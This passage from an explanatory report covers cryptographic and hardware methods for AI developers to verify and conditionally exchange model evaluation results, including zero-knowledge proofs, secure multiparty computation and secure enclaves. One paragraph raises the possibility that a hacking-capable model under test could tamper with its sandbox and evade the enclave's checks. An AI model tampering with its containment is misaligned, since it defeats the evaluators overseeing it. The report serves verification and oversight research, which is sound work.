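The provider fills the large network with "ghost weights" that make it equivalent to the small one. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its result to the numbers it received. If the weights at the end of a layer are all zero, the layer adds nothing and passes the numbers on unchanged. A network might therefore have 80 layers, of which only 20 change the numbers. The provider can also make the layers look wider than they are by confining the useful numbers to a small part of each one. It answers customers with the small model and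 uses the large one only to generate the proofs. Every equation in the proofs holds, and the checker can't see that most of the weights are padding.

Gong and colleagues stress that this doesn't break soundness. The proof is correct, but people have read too much into it. The paper cites two popular guides to cryptocurrency that describe such proofs as confirming a model's size.

Under A and B's condition, a model's size doesn't matter, because a small model that scores 64 is at least as worrying as a large one. Size would matter if they also set a minimum, for example to ensure that both models were near the frontier. However, B could train a small network to recite the test answers and prove, correctly, that it scored 64. A can prevent this by having an evaluator write new questions after B has committed to its weights, though B might still have committed to a different model from the one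 it uses.

The fingerprint is more informative once a model is on sale. Constantin notes that independent evaluators could use these proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves. If B attached proofs to its public replies, A could compare their fingerprint with the one from the test, but an unreleased model has no public replies to compare.

### Proofs about training

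A proof of training would link the fingerprint to the way B trained the model. B could show, for example, how much computing power it had used, or that the test questions were not in its training data. But training repeats a cycle of running the model, working out how to adjust each weight and adjusting it, often millions of times, and a full proof would have to cover every cycle.

Existing systems prove much smaller pieces of training. Xia and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which proves a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, a form of extra training that changes only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, a proof takes two to four minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, or about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor. It doesn't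 prove the training steps, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. Checking a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens would take about 131 seconds, an estimate made by adding up measurements of the separate operations. Such a proof is more like a test result than a record of training, since two very different training runs could lead to the same performance.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a proposal from June 2026, want to cover the largest runs. Earlier analysts had estimated that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. The proposal aims for an extra cost to the developer of less than 10%, by recording everything and proving only a sample:

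1. Before training, the developer commits to the design of the model, its starting weights and the training data.
2. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of selected intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor controls separately hashes the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step at random. The developer reloads the stored weights from that step and runs it again.
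4. A zkVM proves that the results match the recorded roots and that a random sample of the calculations is correct.

Step 3 works only if the second run gives exactly the same numbers as the first. Forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a much smaller model. Computing the Merkle roots should add 0.5% to 1.5%. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each copy of the weights is 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes, a small amount for a large data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the total at 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run, not including the computation needed to generate the proofs.

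Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems. One is that some common ways of dividing a model among chips lose 64% to 89% of their communication speed when the order of additions is fixed. The zkVM would also have to handle floating-point numbers directly, so that it proves what the chips actually did.

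The first version would cover only the initial training of dense models, which excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It would also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If A's model learned to break into networks by practising on them, a proof of its initial training would not cover the stage where it gained that skill.

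## Releasing a finding only if the agreed condition is met

A zero-knowledge proof of A's score convinces B regardless of how B's own model scored. To make a release depend on facts about both developers, A and B could use conditional disclosure of secrets (CDS) or secure multiparty computation (MPC). MPC is more general but usually takes more computation and more messages.

CDS began as a way to stop customers from cheating a database. *Protecting Data Privacy in Private Information Retrieval Schemes* (Gertner, Ishai and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a company that charges for stock information by the item. A customer can hide which stocks interest him by splitting his query among several copies of the database, so that no single copy receives enough to reveal them. But if he sends mismatched queries, he may get more than he paid for, and no single copy can detect the mismatch.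 Gertner and colleagues therefore had the copies disguise their answers so that the customer can read them only if the queries match.

In the general definition, several players each hold an input, and at least one of them knows a secret. The players share a random string. An outsider called Carol knows all the inputs but not the secret or the random string, and each player sends her one message. If the inputs satisfy the condition, Carol can work out the secret. If they don't, the messages she receives are equally likely whatever the secret is, so she learns nothing about it, however powerful her computer. For example, the inputs could be the players' votes on whether to tell Carol the secret, and she would learn it only if a majority agreed.

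### Releasing a secret when two numbers match

Suppose A and B want to give a referee the key to an encrypted file, but only if both ran the same version of the cyberattack test. A's version number is *x*, B's is *y*, and A holds the key, *s*. A and B also share two random numbers, *r* and *t*, which the referee doesn't know. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that they replace each result with its remainder after division by 11. A simple protocol, adapted from one in Gertner and colleagues, has three steps:

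1. A sends the referee *s* + *rx* + *t*.
2. B sends the referee *ry* + *t*.
3. The referee subtracts B's message from A's and gets *s* + *r*(*x* − *y*).

If the versions match, *x* − *y* is 0 and the referee is left with the key, *s*. Suppose *s* = 7, *r* = 3, *t* = 5 and *x* = 4. A sends 7 + 12 + 5 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11. If *y* is also 4, B sends 12 + 5 = 17, which reduces to 6. The referee computes 2 − 6 = −4, which reduces to 7, the correct key. If *y* is 6, B sends 18 + 5 = 23, which reduces to 1, and the referee gets 2 − 1 = 1, the wrong key.

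The referee learns nothing about the key from that 1, because every possible key fits the two messages equally well, each with its own values of *r* and *t*. If the key were 0, for instance, *r* = 5 and *t* = 4 would have produced the same messages. A real system would replace 11 with a prime of about 80 digits, so that *s* could be a full-length encryption key.

The referee has to be someone other than A or B. B knows *r* and *t*, so if it received A's message and knew *x*, it could compute 2 − 3 × 4 − 5 = −15, which is 7 modulo 11, and get the key even with the wrong version of the test. The referee could do the same if B gave it *r* and *t*.

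Basic CDS hides the secret but not the inputs, all of which Carol knows from the start. This is harmless if the inputs are version numbers, but if they were test scores, she would know, for example, that A's model scored 72 and B's scored 64.

Designers can build complicated conditions out of simple ones. To require both of two conditions, they split the secret into two random numbers that add up to it and release one number under each condition. If either condition is enough, they release the whole secret under each. In Gertner and colleagues' construction, communication grows in proportion to the length of the formula that expresses the condition. *Conditional Disclosure of Secrets*, by Applebaum, Arkis and colleagues, shows how to turn a protocol that releases a secret when a condition is true into one that releases it when the condition is false. It also notes that for some conditions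 the best known protocols need communication that grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. A threshold on a test score is not one of these conditions, because its formula is very short.

### Doing without the referee

A and B can avoid the referee by using homomorphic encryption, which lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without being able to read them. The kind needed here lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, and get the result in encrypted form.

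Aiello, Ishai and Reingold (2001), in *Priced Oblivious Transfer*, used this to let a shop sell digital goods without learning what its customers buy. A and B could use the same method to compare version numbers:

1. B encrypts *y* with a key that only B can reverse, and sends the result to A.
2. A picks a random number, *r*, and turns B's message into an encryption of *r*(*y* − *x*) + *s*.
3. A sends this back, and B decrypts it.

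With the same numbers as before, B gets 7 if its version is 4. If its version is 6, it gets 3 × 2 + 7 = 13, which becomes 2. B can't recover the key from that 2 because A has kept *r* secret. A sees only encrypted numbers, so it doesn't learn B's version or whether B got the key.

The condition in the two-developer example is a threshold, which A can break down into tests of single binary digits. B's score fits in seven digits, worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A score is at least 60 if the 64 digit is 1, or if the 32, 16, 8 and 4 digits are all 1, since these add up to 60. The last two digits don't matter, so B encrypts only the first five, each separately, along with a sixth digit that is 1 if B runs the agreed safeguard. A splits its key into two random parts. It releases the first part if the safeguard digit is 1. It releases the whole second part if the 64 digit is 1. It also splits the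 second part into four pieces, one for each of the 32, 16, 8 and 4 digits, and releases each piece if its digit is 1.

B's score of 64 is 1000000 in binary, so B gets the second part of the key from the first digit alone. If B had scored 50, or 0110010, it would get two of the four pieces and random numbers in place of the others, so it could not rebuild the key. Each side sends six encrypted numbers in total. A can send the encrypted report in advance, however long it is, because the protocol only releases the key. As with any of these protocols, B could still encrypt the digits of a false score.

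The disguise depends on the encryption scheme's modulus. It works here because 11 is prime, so a random multiple of any difference other than 0 can take any value from 0 to 10. Suppose the modulus were 15 and B submitted 9 when *x* was 4. The difference is 5, and every multiple of 5 is 0, 5 or 10 modulo 15. B would get 7, 12 or 2, which all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it would learn the secret's remainder when divided by 5. Laur and Lipmaa, in *A New Protocol for Conditional Disclosure of Secrets and Its Applications*, point out that this attack works against Paillier encryption, a homomorphic scheme whose modulus is the product of two large primes. They propose adding random padding to the secret before releasing it. With a 1,024-bit modulus, this leaves room for a 393-bit secret, more than enough for a 256-bit key.

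Laur and Lipmaa also give a protocol for comparing two private numbers, in which one party learns only whether its number is larger. It takes two encrypted numbers for each binary digit, so comparing A's and B's scores would take 14.

These protocols protect A against cheating better than they protect B. Laur and Lipmaa assume that the party holding the secret follows the rules, arguing that service providers are few, have reputations to protect and can be audited. Rival developers have more reason to cheat. For example, A could put the correct part of its key behind the 64 digit and meaningless values behind the other four. If B then complained that its key didn't work, A could infer that B's score was between 60 and 63.

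Aiello and colleagues' shop has another feature that would help if A and B wanted to exchange updates every month. The shop can't see whether a customer has enough money left for a purchase. But each valid purchase gives the customer a random number as a receipt, which the customer must submit in encrypted form to make the next purchase. A customer who cheats once gets no receipt and can never buy again, although the shop doesn't find out. Similarly, A could make each update depend on a receipt from the previous one, so that B would lose access for good the first time it failed the condition.

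### Computing the condition jointly

CDS sends a secret one way. To do the whole job of the trusted intermediary, A and B need a protocol that takes inputs from both and gives an output to both. They would first exchange their reports in encrypted form. Let *a* and *b* be their scores, let *u* and *v* be 1 if A and B respectively run the safeguard and 0 if not, and let *K*₁ and *K*₂ be the keys to A's and B's reports. The function they would compute is

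*f*(*a*, *u*, *K*₁; *b*, *v*, *K*₂) = (*K*₂, *K*₁) if *a* ≥ 60, *b* ≥ 60, *u* = 1 and *v* = 1,

*f*(*a*, *u*, *K*₁; *b*, *v*, *K*₂) = (no, no) otherwise.

A receives the first item in the brackets and B receives the second. If A meets its own part of the condition and still receives "no", it can infer that B failed at least one part. A practical version would also check each key against a hash its owner supplied earlier, so that neither developer could submit a useless key.

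MPC can compute this function, or any other that a computer can. The oldest general method for two parties is the garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. A and B write the function as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND and OR, connected by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. A then encrypts the circuit, and B runs it without seeing what the wires carry.

For every wire, A picks two long random numbers, called labels. One stands for 0 and the other for 1, and only A knows which is which. Take an AND gate with one input for whether B's score is high enough and another for whether B runs the safeguard. Call the labels for the first input *P*₀ and *P*₁, those for the second *Q*₀ and *Q*₁, and those for the output *R*₀ and *R*₁. A encrypts an output label for each combination of inputs:

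| Score high enough | Safeguard running | Labels that unlock the row | Label inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | *P*₀ and *Q*₀ | *R*₀ |
| 0 | 1 | *P*₀ and *Q*₁ | *R*₀ |
| 1 | 0 | *P*₁ and *Q*₀ | *R*₀ |
| 1 | 1 | *P*₁ and *Q*₁ | *R*₁ |

A shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to B. If B holds *P*₁ and *Q*₁, it can open only one row, which gives it *R*₁. B doesn't know whether *R*₁ stands for 0 or 1, but it can use the label to open a row of the next gate. B continues through the circuit to the final output, which it decodes using A's list of what the output labels mean.

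To start, B needs a label for each binary digit of every input. A sends the labels for its own digits, which look random to B. B's own digits are harder, because B must get only the matching label without revealing the digit to A. Cryptographers call this oblivious transfer. Laur and Lipmaa build it from the equality test. B sends its digit in encrypted form, and A releases the label for 0 if the digit equals 0 and the label for 1 if it equals 1.

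The circuit for A and B is tiny. Checking each of the two scores against 60 takes four gates, and combining the results for both scores and both safeguards takes three more, for a total of 11. Releasing two keys of 256 digits adds 512 gates, one for each digit. If each encrypted row takes up 16 bytes, the tables total about 33 kilobytes. Checking the keys against hashes would add many more gates than the rest of the circuit contains, but an ordinary computer could still handle them easily.

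This basic version assumes that both developers follow the rules and only try to learn what they can from the messages, which cryptographers call semi-honest behaviour. If A is dishonest, it could garble a different circuit, such as one that outputs B's exact score. As one defence, A can prepare many garbled circuits and let B open and inspect a random sample before running the rest. This multiplies the work, which matters little for such a small circuit.

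Secret sharing, the other main approach, suits larger groups. Each party splits its input into random pieces and gives one to each of several servers. Working modulo 1,000, A could split its score of 72 into 905 and 167, and B could split its score of 64 into 310 and 754. A single piece reveals nothing about the score it came from. The first server adds 905 and 310 to get 215, and the second adds 167 and 754 to get 921. Adding these two results modulo 1,000 gives 136, the sum of the two scores.

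Multiplication takes more work, because the servers have to communicate. To multiply two shared numbers, *x* and *y*, they can use shares of two random numbers, *c* and *d*, and of their product, *cd*, all prepared in advance. The servers reveal *x* − *c* and *y* − *d*, which look random, and then use the identity

*xy* = *cd* + (*x* − *c*)*d* + (*y* − *d*)*c* + (*x* − *c*)(*y* − *d*).

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side from the revealed numbers and the shares it already holds. Comparisons need many such multiplications. Garbled circuits send more data than secret sharing but need only a few rounds of messages, so they tend to work better over long distances, while secret sharing does better when the servers have a fast connection.

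### Running a language model under MPC

A and B might also want to run the test itself under MPC. A could then question B's model without seeing its weights, and B would never see the questions. This would take vastly more computation than comparing two scores.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much MPC slows a model down. They used an MPC system called SIGMA as the basis for checking which model a provider runs. For one pass through Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, their method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method they knew of, which dated from 2024. They say zero-knowledge methods are thousands of times slower than running a model normally, which would make MPC more than a hundred times slower. MPC may no longer be faster than zero-knowledge methods, because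 FlashProve's overhead is less than a hundredfold, although Anthropic measured it on a different model.

Proofs also suit long answers better, because the prover can produce the proof after the model has finished writing. Under MPC, the parties must jointly generate each token before starting the next. Even at one second per token, a test of a million tokens would take nearly 12 days.

If A and B did run a model this way, Pal and colleagues' check could help A confirm that B hadn't swapped in another model. In their setting, a customer sends a hidden prompt to a provider that runs a public model. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions, arranged so that they don't affect the rest of the text. The model's output at those positions should match values that a trusted party recorded earlier. The provider can't see which tokens are extra, and its chance of guessing all three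 positions in a 100-token prompt is about one in 177,000.

The outputs are a sensitive fingerprint of the model. Honest runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9 on the distance measure Pal and colleagues used, while a single extra training step changed the output by at least 471. However, a provider that skipped one random token of the 103 would escape detection 97% of the time. Because B's model is secret, the recorded values would have to come from an evaluator whom B trusts with the weights and A trusts to report the values correctly.

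### Beets, wages and advertisements

Organisations that don't fully trust one another have used MPC since 2008, mostly for simple calculations. In January of that year, Danish farmers used it in an auction to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. *Secure MPC goes live* describes the auction as the first large-scale practical application of MPC. Buyers and sellers submitted bids, and the auction had to find the price at which supply matched demand. A farmer's bids show how much a contract is worth to him, and the sugar company Danisco could have used that information against him in later negotiations.

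According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, hiring an outside consultancy as auctioneer would have been very expensive. Instead, Danisco, the growers' association DKS and the research project SIMAP shared the role. Farmers sent encrypted bids to a database, and three servers computed the price and the quantity each bidder would trade. The auction had 1,200 bidders and involved around 25,000 tons, and the computation took about half an hour.

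In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used MPC to study pay. Companies had refused to share raw wage data because of privacy concerns. With MPC, 114 companies contributed figures on 166,705 employees, about 16% of the workforce in Greater Boston. The measured gap between men's and women's pay was larger than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated.

Google uses a more specialised protocol to measure whether advertisements lead to purchases in shops. Google knows who saw an advertisement, and the advertiser knows who bought the product. The protocol lets them count the people who did both without revealing who those people are.

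These cases show that wary organisations can be willing to contribute data they would otherwise keep private if MPC protects it. But none of the outputs was as sensitive as a rival's full report. The Boston companies received statistics about a large group, and no company could gain a rival's secrets by quitting early. A and B would each receive the other's secret, so whichever receives it first has a reason to quit before the exchange is complete.

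### Who gets the answer first

In the garbled circuit, B reaches the final output before A. B could then take A's key and disconnect, leaving A with nothing. *On the Fairness of Finite Boolean Functions* (Makriyannis, 2012) defines MPC as completely fair if both parties learn the desired output whenever one of them does.

A simple argument gives reason to doubt that A and B can exchange keys fairly by sending messages to each other. Suppose they had a fair protocol with ten messages, the last of them from B to A. B would have everything it needs to get A's key before sending the tenth message, so for the protocol to be fair, A must be able to get B's key without that message. The tenth message is therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes the ninth, and so on, until A and B are exchanging keys without sending any messages, which is impossible.

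This argument is only a sketch, because a protocol might use randomness to hide which message matters. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) proved a result that covers such protocols. He considered two parties who exchange messages to agree on a random coin toss. At every point, each party has a fallback result that it would use if the other stopped responding. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message and usually match by the end, so at least one message must make them more likely to match.

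If A wants heads, it can cheat by following the protocol until that stage and then checking its own fallback. If the fallback is heads, A sends one more message before quitting, which makes B's fallback more likely to be heads too. If it is tails, A quits at once, so B keeps its earlier fallback.

Cleve worked out the average effect of 4*r* + 1 such strategies on a protocol with *r* rounds. If honest parties agree with a probability of at least ½ + ε, at least one strategy shifts the odds of the other party's result by

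ε / (4*r* + 1).

For a protocol of 100 rounds in which honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the shift is at least 0.12 percentage points. More rounds make the shift smaller but can't make it negligible. Cleve also described a protocol in which the greatest possible shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the shift takes four times as many rounds.

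If A and B could exchange secrets fairly, they could toss a fair coin. Each would pick 0 or 1 at random and they would exchange their choices, with matching choices counting as heads. If one quit, neither would have learned the other's choice, and the remaining party could toss its own coin. Cleve showed that no such coin toss exists, so a completely fair exchange of secrets is also impossible, whatever encryption A and B use.

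The result applies when at least half of the participants may cheat, which is always the case for two parties who distrust each other. MPC can guarantee fairness if a majority is honest. A and B could therefore copy the Danish auction and add a third server run by an independent evaluator. The exchange would be fair as long as no two of the three colluded, but A and B would again need an institution they both trust.

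### Releasing the keys little by little

A and B can reduce the problem without a third server by exchanging their keys one bit at a time. The MPC protocol first checks the condition and gives each developer a separate commitment to every bit of the other's key. A then opens the commitment to its first bit, B does the same, and they continue in turn. If B stops early, it is at most one bit ahead, so brute-forcing the rest of A's key would take B about half as many attempts as A would need for B's key.

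This is reasonably fair only if both developers have similar computing power. Suppose B stops when each side still lacks 60 binary digits of the key it needs. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would need up to 37 years to try every possibility, but a thousand such computers would need only 13 days. A developer with far more chips than its rival could stop when it can finish the search but its rival can't. Stopping even earlier still reveals that both developers met the condition, because the commitments arrive only if they have.

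### A referee for disputes

Alternatively, A and B could name a referee who does nothing unless one of them complains. The referee publishes an encryption key, which A and B each use to encrypt the key to their own report so that only the referee can decrypt it. The MPC protocol checks that each encrypted report key is correct before giving it to the other developer. A and B then exchange the unencrypted report keys directly. If B takes A's key and withholds its own, A sends B's encrypted key to the referee, who decrypts it for A.

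The referee also needs a rule for the case where B receives A's sealed key and disconnects before A receives B's. If B then asks the referee to open A's key, the referee first requires B's key, checks it and passes it to A, so B can't get A's report without giving up its own.

If all goes well, the referee learns nothing and may not even know that the exchange took place. In a dispute, it learns the keys but can't read the reports unless it also has the encrypted files. A and B therefore need to trust this referee less than an intermediary who holds both reports, but it could still refuse to act when called or help one side cheat. They could split the referee's decryption key among five institutions, for example, so that any three could open a sealed key together. An American and a Chinese developer might find it easier to agree on five institutions, each acceptable to at least one of them,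 than on a single one that both accept.

### Whether a deposit can deter cheating

A and B could also make cheating expensive. Each would place a deposit with a custodian or in a program on a blockchain, and a developer that failed to release its key by the deadline would forfeit its deposit to the other. If *G* is what B gains by stopping early and *q* is the probability that it actually loses its deposit, *D*, then the deposit deters B only if

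*q* × *D* > *G*.

B gets A's report whether or not it cheats, so *G*, its gain from cheating, comes only from keeping its own report from A. In the reveal-or-withhold table, *G* is the difference between 4 and 3. But *G* could be billions of dollars if exclusive knowledge of how to draw out a powerful capability gives a developer a lead of several months. If *G* is $2 billion and a cheater has an 80% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter cheating.

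A large developer might be able to afford that, because tying up $2.5 billion for a day costs about $340,000 at an interest rate of 5% a year. A short deadline also helps because B has to decide whether to cheat before it has time to study A's report and work out what exclusivity would be worth.

But experience with blockchains suggests that penalties are least reliable when the stakes are highest. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) concludes that monitoring people and punishing those who break their commitments falls short when a single defection can occasionally bring an enormous gain. It cites an incident in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million. The gain from a dangerous-capability finding could be a hundred times larger.

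A large deposit also gives B a new reason to attack A. B could flood A's network with traffic so that A missed the deadline and lost its deposit despite trying to release its key. Sun and colleagues warn of attacks that block other parties' commitments in this way. They also describe how the operators who decide the order of blockchain transactions can profit from their position. With billions at stake, B could afford to bribe an operator to delay A's message.

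Deposits are even less likely to deter a state. A government might value a military advantage more than any sum it could deposit, and it could order a custodian on its territory to return the money. The deposit would therefore have to be held somewhere that neither government controls.

A and B could use a smaller deposit if they exchanged their reports in stages, as in the adapted North Korean escrow. The same money could secure each stage in turn, so it would only have to exceed the gain from withholding the most valuable part.

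## Letting sealed hardware act as the go-between

A secure enclave can do the trusted intermediary's job on one machine. A and B each send their secrets into a sealed area of a processor, where a program checks the condition, releases what the two sides agreed to release and erases the rest. Enclaves work at close to normal speed, so they can run an entire language model, not just compare two scores. But A and B have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine.

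### How attestation works

Before sending anything, A needs to know that the machine's owner can't read its data and that the machine is running the agreed program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) traces both assurances to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

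To keep data private, the chip creates a separate key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. That key stays inside the processor, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An owner who removes a memory module and reads it should find only encrypted data.

Attestation shows A which program is running:

1. As the enclave starts, the system hashes each layer of software, from the firmware up to the final program, before running it.
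2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for receiving data.
3. A sends the enclave a random number.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the hashes, the enclave's new public key and A's random number.
5. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against the ones it expects. If they match, A encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read it.

The random number proves that the statement doesn't come from an earlier, honest session. A can learn which hashes to expect by building the software itself from public source code, but this works only if the same source code always produces an identical file. The lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in microcode, are closed-source, so A has to trust the manufacturer for those.

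Attestation proves what code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, points out. If A and B's program had a bug like the ones Keegan Ryan found in Google's, the chip would still sign the program's hash.

### Running the exchange

Trask and colleagues use the classic example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances to each other. The millionaires send their balances to an enclave, which names the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down.

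A and B could do much the same. They write a program that takes both scores, the evidence about both safeguards and both reports, and each developer builds it and notes its hash. One of them rents the machine, but the only special power this gives it is to switch the machine off. Both check the attestation, then send their encrypted inputs. If the condition holds, the program encrypts each report for the other developer, sends both and shuts down. Otherwise it reports only that the condition failed and shuts down. In either case the chip destroys the memory key, which makes anything left in the memory modules unreadable.

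Fairness remains a problem because the host controls the network connection. If A hosts the enclave, A could receive B's report and block its own from reaching B. A neutral host would solve this. Alternatively, each developer could run its own enclave containing a sealed copy of the other's report. Both enclaves would open the reports only after an agreed message appeared on a public ledger, where neither developer could hide it from the other. But B's report would then be on a machine in A's building, which is risky if A knows how to break into enclaves.

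An enclave can also run the test itself. A loads its model's weights, an evaluator loads the questions and the program computes the score of 72, so B doesn't have to take A's word for the result. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that responses took about 21% longer for Mistral-7B (7 billion weights) and 27% to 30% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 30 billion). Even a 30% slowdown is trivial compared with the extra computation a zero-knowledge proof requires.

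Model size is a bigger constraint. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion weights needs at least several hundred. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current enclaves are typically unsuitable for frontier models whose weights fill several terabytes. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips should help because they encrypt the links between chips, which lets the protection cover several chips at once (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

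A cyberattack test also means running a model with strong hacking skills inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that if the model tampered with its sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the hashes normally describe the software as it was at launch, so A and B would need a separate check for changes during the test.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an evaluation of this kind in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Neither organisation risked a real secret, because GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of the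 model and the data. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code, and an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it on the real files. The enclave sent the results to the researcher and then shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the code. A serious test would have much more code to review, and lawyers would probably want to see it too, so 28 minutes is a minimum. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, but A would want to hide its architecture from B.

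The double-blind test that Isaac and colleagues announced in August 2026 was larger and used real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered hazards including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

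The two sides may want to hide code as well as data, which makes it hard for either to check what the other's code does. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But Gemini's code relied on private functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the check did not cover all of it, which AVERI knew when it went ahead.

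AVERI also had to trust Google more than would be ideal. An enclave protects an outsider as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the operating system's build. An evaluator on good terms with Google might accept these conditions, but A would be unwise to accept them from B.

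Trask and colleagues conclude that computing speed is no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review now take up most of the effort.

### Arrow's paradox

A and B might not want to fix a threshold in advance. A might prefer to find out what B's report is worth before deciding whether to trade. But as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out, a buyer who inspects information before paying for it already has it.

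*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting AI agents do the inspecting inside an enclave. The seller gives its agent the secret, and the buyer gives its agent a budget. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, they bargain over the price, and each accepts or exits. If both accept, the enclave releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, or time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

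Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, but only 40 if the seller has to develop it alone. Without an enclave, the buyer could take whatever the seller revealed and pay nothing, so the seller reveals nothing and gets 40. With an enclave, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the seller gets 70 and the buyer gets 30. A and B could compensate each other with reports instead of money.

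A zero-knowledge proof can't replace this kind of inspection, because the buyer has to know which claims to ask the seller to prove. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, sees a proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, and ends up buying an elephant. Similarly, B could prove that its report contains a working elicitation method, but A might later discover that the method works only on B's model.

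AI agents may misjudge the price. A budget cap limits the buyer's losses, and the seller's agent can reject offers that are too low. Stephenson and colleagues call the arrangement surprisingly robust to such errors. However, in the case they work out in full, the payment can be wrong by up to twice the highest intended price, and half of all deals fail. The buyer then gains on average only if the seller's intended share is below 6/11, which is a narrow range because their bargaining rule always gives the seller more than half.

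The companies that run the enclaves might also be tempted to steal a valuable secret. To make this harder, A and B could split the secret among several companies' enclaves, so that any *k* of them could reconstruct it but *k* − 1 could not. Let *ω* be the value of the secret, *p* the chance that any one conspirator gives the theft away, and *C* the penalty each of them pays if it comes to light. If these chances are independent, all *k* conspirators escape detection with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and each gains *ω*/*k*. Stealing the secret doesn't pay if

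(1 − *p*)ᵏ × *ω*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] × *C*,

so the most valuable secret that the companies can safely hold is worth

*kC* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For example, if *p* is 0.3, *k* is 3 and *C* is 10, the conspirators escape with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and the limit is 30 × 0.657 / 0.343, or about 57. With a single company it would be about 4.

The inequality in the paper's main text uses *p*ᵏ as the chance of detection, which would lower the limit to about 0.8. This must be a mistake, because it would make larger conspiracies harder to detect and because the solution printed beside it matches the formula above.

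Stephenson and colleagues roughly estimate a limit of $1 billion for real cloud companies. They assume that three out of five companies would have to collude, that each has a 0.5% chance of exposing the theft, and that collusion makes exposure more likely. They also assume that a company caught stealing would lose its whole enclave business, worth $7.5 billion. If collusion adds no risk of exposure, the limit falls to about $340 million. If exclusive knowledge of A's report were worth $2 billion, as in the deposit example, its value would exceed both limits. A government could also order a theft and leave the company to pay the penalty.

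Several of the paper's contributors had commercial ties to this technology or to AI agents. Stephenson and Sun worked at Pantera Capital, which invests in blockchain companies. Miller worked at Flashbots and Teleport, which build products that use enclaves. Parikh worked at both the University of Chicago and Nous Research, an AI company.

### Inspectors that forget

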